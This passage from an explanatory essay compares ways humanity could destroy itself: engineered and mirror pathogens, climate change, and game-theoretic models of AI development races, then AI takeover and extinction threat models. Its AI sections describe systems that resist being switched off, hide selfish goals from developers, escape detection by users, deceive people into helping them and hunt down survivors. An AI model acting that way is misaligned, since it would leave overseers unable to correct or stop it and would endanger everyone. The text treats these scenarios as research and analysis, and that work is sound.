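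Vermeer's team reached much the same view. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, but it would still have to reach communities that had shut themselves off. It could do so by spreading unnoticed. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a scenario in which a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before causing symptoms. An island that closed its borders after the first deaths might then be too late.

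An island that closed its borders before a pandemic arrived would be a good refuge if it could support itself. A ranking of 20 island nations as refuges put New Zealand second, according to the University of Otago.

Some organisms might spread without human contact. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. They thought such bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria became established in soil and wildlife, avoiding other people would give little protection, and the bacteria could also destroy the plants and animals that survivors ate.

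### Climate change

No person or country can cause dangerous warming alone, but almost every country contributes to it. Rosenberg calls this a free-rider problem, in which every government has an incentive to abandon any agreement to cut emissions. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 4, and that every country gains 10 if all cut, 5 if half do, and so on in proportion. If all cut, each is 6 better off. But a country that stops cutting saves 4 and hardly changes the climate, so eventually they all stop. Once fewer than 40% are still cutting, the countries that are still doing so are worse off than if none had started. Rosenberg adds that some governments may not want to limit warming at all. Russia, for example, exports oil and gas, and could gain farmland and easier access to its Arctic coast.

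Kemp (2023) rejects this account in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*. Burning less coal and oil also gives a country cleaner air, better health and more secure energy. If these benefits were worth 5 in the illustration, cutting emissions would be each country's best choice whatever the others did. Kemp attributes the delay mainly to the fossil-fuel industry and the wealthy people who profit from it. Rosenberg also thinks that firms shape what governments do, but expects owners of oil and coal to keep undercutting the price of clean energy. The falling price of renewable energy supports Kemp's view and has already made the highest-emission scenarios less likely.

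The published argument against extinction from climate change is that people could always live somewhere. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who study such risks, both conclude that the direct risk of extinction is very low. Vermeer's team expects that people would survive ordinary warming by moving, even as far as the poles. Bostrom's example of warming that could destroy civilisation is an imaginary world that heats up by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3.

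Kemp objects that Ord and MacAskill answer easier questions, such as whether the whole Earth would become uninhabitable or large-scale farming impossible. People could die out without either happening. Climate change probably played a part in every past mass extinction, and researchers have paid too little attention to warming above 3 degrees. Kemp gives an 18% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would cause at least 4.5 degrees of warming. In one simple model, certain clouds could break up at very high concentrations, adding about 8 degrees more. Kemp says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could cause extinction, but that no single hazard is likely to be enough.

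To show how several hazards might combine, Kemp imagines a world that has warmed by 4 degrees by 2075. An American-led alliance sprays particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which raises international tensions, and a nuclear war stops the spraying. The few billion survivors then face sudden warming, new diseases and an escaped smallpox virus, and the last person dies in New Zealand. Kemp presents this as speculation. The scenario explains how billions could die much better than it explains how every scattered group of survivors could die. But dependence on spraying is a real vulnerability, because the particles hide warming only while people keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped, decades of warming could arrive within years.

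### From collapse to extinction

The harm from a sudden end to spraying grows when industry fails, whereas most of the other processes slow down. Nuclear war uses up warheads and destroys the organisations that launch them, and a disease that spreads between people eventually has fewer people left to infect. Greenhouse gas emissions fall when factories close, although the warming persists. Rosenberg cites an estimate that 35% of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air after a century, and 10% after 10,000 years. The acid in Ratzke's flasks similarly remained after the bacteria that produced it had begun to die.

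Survivors would also inherit food stored for a much larger population. If the world's food stocks could feed eight billion people for three months, they could feed 800,000 people for 2,500 years. Most of the food would spoil long before then, and much of it would be out of reach, but survivors near a large store would have years to learn to farm. Past populations have recovered from very heavy losses. Plague killed about 40% of Europeans between 1347 and 1352, and Rosenberg cites research that found the larger cities had returned to their earlier size by the sixteenth century. However, those cities could trade with neighbours and take in migrants, which survivors of a global disaster might not be able to do.

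Several disasters together could remove some of these protections. A nuclear war might leave countries unable to contain an epidemic, and an epidemic might leave too few people to keep farms and power stations running. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers combinations more plausible than most single causes, but still thinks total extinction would be very difficult to bring about.

Engineered disease comes closest to meeting the threshold for human extinction. Pathogens multiply without factories or further orders, and they can reach people whom no one meant to attack. Vermeer's team identified another route, the secret production of a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, which could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. But that would take a huge industrial effort, which would have to be hidden from international monitoring, whereas a pathogen might need only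 one laboratory.

The risk of disease killing everyone is very uncertain. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged the chance of extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen "extremely low". Ord put it as high as 1 in 30 for the coming century, which critics consider too high. Both estimates are largely judgements, because nobody has seen such a pathogen or knows how many isolated communities it would miss.

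## How AI-driven extinction compares

An AI system that killed everyone would be a borderline case of self-extinction. People would have caused their own extinction by building the system, much as Ratzke's bacteria died in acid they had released. But a system that acted on its own goals would also resemble a competing species. Most of the models cover only how people come to build such a system, with developers risking everyone's lives because each wants to get ahead of the others.

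### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and each team picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

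Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

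s = μ/(en),

or full safety if this is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five choose s = 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, it rises from 50% to 67%, because the stronger team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the lead is often small.

Setting e at 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe if the disaster is extinction. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 0 and extinction at −900. Then e is 0.1 on the model's scale, and even ten competing teams would take full precautions. The model therefore predicts reckless racing among teams that hate each other or that don't think a disaster would be much worse than losing.

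### Prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could substitute for human thought in most work. The first country to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still builds it first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger.

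Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the increase is 16. The table shows what one country can expect for two values of c.

| Danger c | Both careful | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | Only its rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | 14 |

When c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 50 each instead of 60. When c is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. But both accelerating is still an equilibrium, so the countries have to trust each other to be careful, like nuclear rivals who would both rather not strike first.

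*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, works out how likely doom must be for the game to change in this way. Let winning be worth W, let doom be a loss of D, and let the outcome be worth 0 if nobody builds. A side that builds alone, with a probability q of doom, can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is negative, so pausing is better if the rival pauses, when

q > W/(W + D).

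The switch comes at 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing the race would be makes no difference, because a side that pauses along with its rival hasn't lost. One commenter points out that leaders might value winning very highly if they thought superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could save them from ageing and death.

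*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of those who want to race. If superintelligence would let one state overpower every other, rivals have reason to attack that state's data centres before it succeeds. A state that lost control of such a system would also face something able to defeat any army. The paper concludes that informed, rational states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a race model could create conditions for cooperation.

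*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a prisoner's dilemma between countries, but it measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula gives no weight to everyone dying, so countries in the model have no reason to slow down.

The strongest case against restraint comes from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and the table above shows the basic idea. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 16 by accelerating too, whether c is 10 or 30, because it faces the same danger whether or not it accelerates. In Tan's model of a race already under way, a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions under which players deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it.

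This cancellation holds only if a second country adds little to the danger by accelerating. Two accelerating countries could well be more dangerous than one, since each has less time to test its system. Suppose that c is 30 if one country accelerates and 50 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival then expects 14 if it stays careful and only 10 if it accelerates.

Tan proposes making developers liable for harm or having the winner share the prize. Tan argues that the threat of liability would deter reckless deployment even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction, because developers can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be. If sharing the prize halved the gap between A and B, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, and the countries would face a problem of trust instead of a prisoner's dilemma, even at a danger of 10.

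Countries that differ in strength may also choose differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions in which both countries race, both pause, or both pause only if they trust each other. In another case, the leading country pauses, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. The model assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing becomes each country's best choice once its leaders think a catastrophe would be bad enough.

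### Firms that want only profit

Even firms with no concern for human life may restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, up to a speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

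Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both keep pace with safety research. When the effective rate of disaster is below this difference, racing is worth the risk even if the rival races too, and the firms abandon restraint. When the rate is above (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, so both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, the firms may end up either racing or keeping to a safe pace. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

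Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same discount rate of 3 and constant disaster rate of 0.9, the firms can sustain a safe pace if they see each other's progress within about 0.6 units of time. At a disaster rate of 0.6, they have to see it within about 0.09. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but in their model, teams choose a level of safety only once and can't respond to what a rival does.

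Restraint may also become harder as AGI gets closer. In a version of Abraham and colleagues' model with many rounds, countries also earn ordinary benefits from AI in each round before AGI arrives. With c at 10, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 6 if AGI arrives in that round. If the chance of arrival is 10% per round, both countries stay careful as long as careful development earns at least 0.67 more per round in ordinary benefits than accelerating does. That minimum rises to 6 if the chance is 50%.

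*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) claims that AI development has the same structure as other collective action traps, including competition that keeps working hours long. Dasdan's framework requires defection to be a dominant strategy. This holds in the first row of the table above but not in the second, so whether AI fits depends on how dangerous it is and how much people value winning. Dasdan also cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands. Those drones mostly harm the enemy, whereas an uncontrolled AI could kill the people who built it.

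### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a simple AI race. In each round a player chose safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a costly setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

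Players often chose unsafe development, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. In the main analysis, which covered 338 people, players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. The effect of falling behind was less certain, since it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first choices. The tests for these two patterns were not planned in advance.

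The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment shows how people respond to competition, not how they treat a shared danger. It does suggest that trust could break down quickly in a real race. The players reacted to each other much as the countries do in the table's second row, where one country's acceleration makes it worthwhile for the other to accelerate too.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to more than two players. According to its title, the models followed extreme policies and varied less than people did. If companies or governments let such models make their decisions, fewer players may depart from the common pattern of choices, whether that pattern is safe or unsafe.

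Different models can still disagree. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presents language models with prisoner's dilemmas and other games framed as realistic dangers. In one scenario, a defence minister asks whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up development. This is a single example and neither model faced any consequences, so it is weak evidence of what they would do with real power.

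### What sets AI apart

The race models end when the disaster strikes, but whether anyone survives depends on what the AI does next. Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that radiation from a nuclear accident may spread, but not deliberately. A highly intelligent AI with harmful goals could anticipate people's attempts to contain it.

This would make refuges less useful. If 1,000 isolated communities each had an independent 1% chance of escaping a disease, the chance that at least one escaped would be 99.996%. But a system that searched for survivors and found half of the remaining communities each year would leave about one after ten years.

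Unlike overfishing or an epidemic, an AI system also might not weaken as people died. It depends on people only while they run its power stations, make its chips and repair its machines. Hendrycks expects that AI systems could eventually do without people. Until then, a system that killed everyone would soon stop working, like Parvinen and Dieckmann's consumer, which dies out with its food. A system able to plan ahead would therefore have reason to wait, but one that made a mistake or had no goal of surviving might not wait.

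Vermeer's team at RAND considered what an AI would need to cause extinction deliberately. It would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running afterwards. A system would need much less than this to cause a very deadly disaster.

Many AI systems may be copies of one model, which increases the danger that they all make the same choice. Suppose ten AI systems check every order at a dangerous laboratory. Any one of them can stop a harmful order, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all ten miss one harmful order in ten billion. If they are exact copies that see the same information, they all miss the same 10%.

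Using many different AI systems reduces the risk of disaster when every system would have to fail, but increases it when a single dangerous design is enough, as in the unilateralist's curse.

Unlike a nuclear winter, which benefits nobody, an AI that worked as intended could cure diseases and make its owners extremely rich, so a pause is harder to justify. In the LessWrong post's formula, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable. If winning were worth ten times as much and doom were no worse, the risk would have to be above about 53%.

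### Would selection produce selfish AI systems?

An AI system can harm people without hating them. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour "selfish" systems, meaning ones that spread themselves at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some types spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three conditions, because developers copy and adapt successful models and drop the rest.

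Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI systems goals and limits. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the less scrupulous one may earn more and attract more users. A system that is hard to switch off, or that has made itself essential to a business, is more likely to stay in use. Companies that keep tight control lose business to those that give their systems more freedom. This selection could be very fast, since developers can replace AI systems far more quickly than people can raise children.

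In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that selection among AI systems is closer to breeding than to evolution in the wild. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders have made many of them gentle by not breeding from those that bite. Developers likewise decide which systems to copy and can reject those that show signs of deceit or a desire for power. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" by copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

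Selection by people protects them only if they can detect bad behaviour often enough. Suppose a version of an AI system that secretly breaks rules spreads 10% faster than an honest one in each round of copying, unless users catch and delete it. If users catch 5% of the rule-breakers each round, the rule-breakers multiply by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045 relative to the honest version and eventually take over. If users catch 15%, the figure is 0.935 and the rule-breakers die out. The break-even rate is about 9%.

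They must also want to remove it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since some breeders want aggressive dogs and armies may want lethal machines. A company might likewise keep a system that made money by harming other people. But most customers don't want an AI that deceives them, so competition can also favour honesty where customers can recognise it.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI could hide its selfishness from its breeders. They object that the AI would have to be selfish already, so hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. This answers Hendrycks' evolutionary argument, but instrumental convergence could still lead an AI to resist being switched off, even without many generations of selection.

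### Takeover and extinction

If AI systems took control away from people, humanity wouldn't necessarily die out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's possible future to the situation of gorillas, whose fate now depends on people. Gorillas are endangered but still exist. An AI might keep people alive because it needed them or had been designed to value them, or it might leave them alive because killing them wasn't worth the effort.

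People have taken over habitats and so wiped out species they had no wish to harm. An AI that wanted land and energy for its own projects could do the same to humans. A takeover would make human extinction more likely even if the AI didn't aim for it, because people could no longer stop whatever threatened them.

People could also use AI to take power from one another. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled a state's superintelligence would have enormous power at home, which could end democracy even if the system obeyed them perfectly. That would be disastrous for freedom, but people would survive. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if someone used an obedient AI to design a disease. Studies that group all these outcomes as "catastrophe" therefore overstate the evidence for extinction.

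### Forecasts

The LessWrong post cites an October 2025 Yahoo News/YouGov poll in which 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. AI researchers also take the danger seriously. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of extinction from AI are often around 5%. They cite a late 2023 survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, depending on how the question was worded.

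These figures cover only AI, so they don't show how it compares with other threats. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists on several threats, and "superforecasters" with good records on shorter-term questions, how likely each threat was to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The table gives their median answers alongside Toby Ord's 2020 estimates, which cover the next century and include a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

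| Threat | Specialists, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered disease | 1% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | no figure | no figure | 0.1% |

AI has the highest estimate in all three columns, but the estimates vary greatly. The specialists' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times theirs for engineered disease. Specialists know more about their subject, but people who are especially worried about a threat may be more likely to study it. Superforecasters have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but that skill may not carry over to an event that has never happened. The estimates also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so their ranking is more useful than their exact percentages.

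### Speed, refuge and the chance to learn

People might get a warning from a smaller AI disaster. Tan expects such warnings to fail because they leave the prize for winning as large as before. But they could change what leaders believe about the risk. In the LessWrong post's example, a disaster that raised both sides' estimate of doom from 5% to 15% would make a mutual pause stable, because the threshold is 10%. The two sides would still have to trust each other, and the warning would have to come while people could still switch the systems off.

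The table compares ways a species, or humanity in particular, might destroy itself. The last row covers the case where an AI system has escaped human control.

| Mechanism | What drives it | Speed | Who might escape | Chance to learn in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary suicide | A trait that helps its carriers against their neighbours but harms them all | Slow spread, often followed by a sudden crash | Separate populations | Little, unless the species can foresee the crash |
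| The same gamble by everyone | Each agent picks the option that is best for itself | One event, perhaps after many safe generations | Those who chose differently or were out of reach | Good if disasters are local, none if the first is global |
| Exhausting a shared resource | Users expect others to take what they leave | Years or decades | Users with another source of food | Good while the decline is visible and reversible |
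| Too little protection | Each payment mostly benefits others | Depends on the threat | Depends on the threat | Poor if nobody knows where the threshold is |
| Low fertility | Small families in every community | Centuries | Any group that keeps having enough children | Very good |
| Nuclear war | Fear that the other side will strike first | Hours of war, then years of famine | Islands that can feed themselves | Some, from near misses |
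| Engineered disease | Malice or an accident in one group | Weeks to years | Communities that isolate themselves early | Some, from smaller outbreaks |
| Climate change | Emissions from many countries | Decades to centuries | People in cooler regions | Good, unless warming is sudden |
| AI | A race for a large prize, then possibly the system's own goals | Unknown, possibly very fast | Few, if the system looks for survivors | Some before control is lost, very little afterwards |
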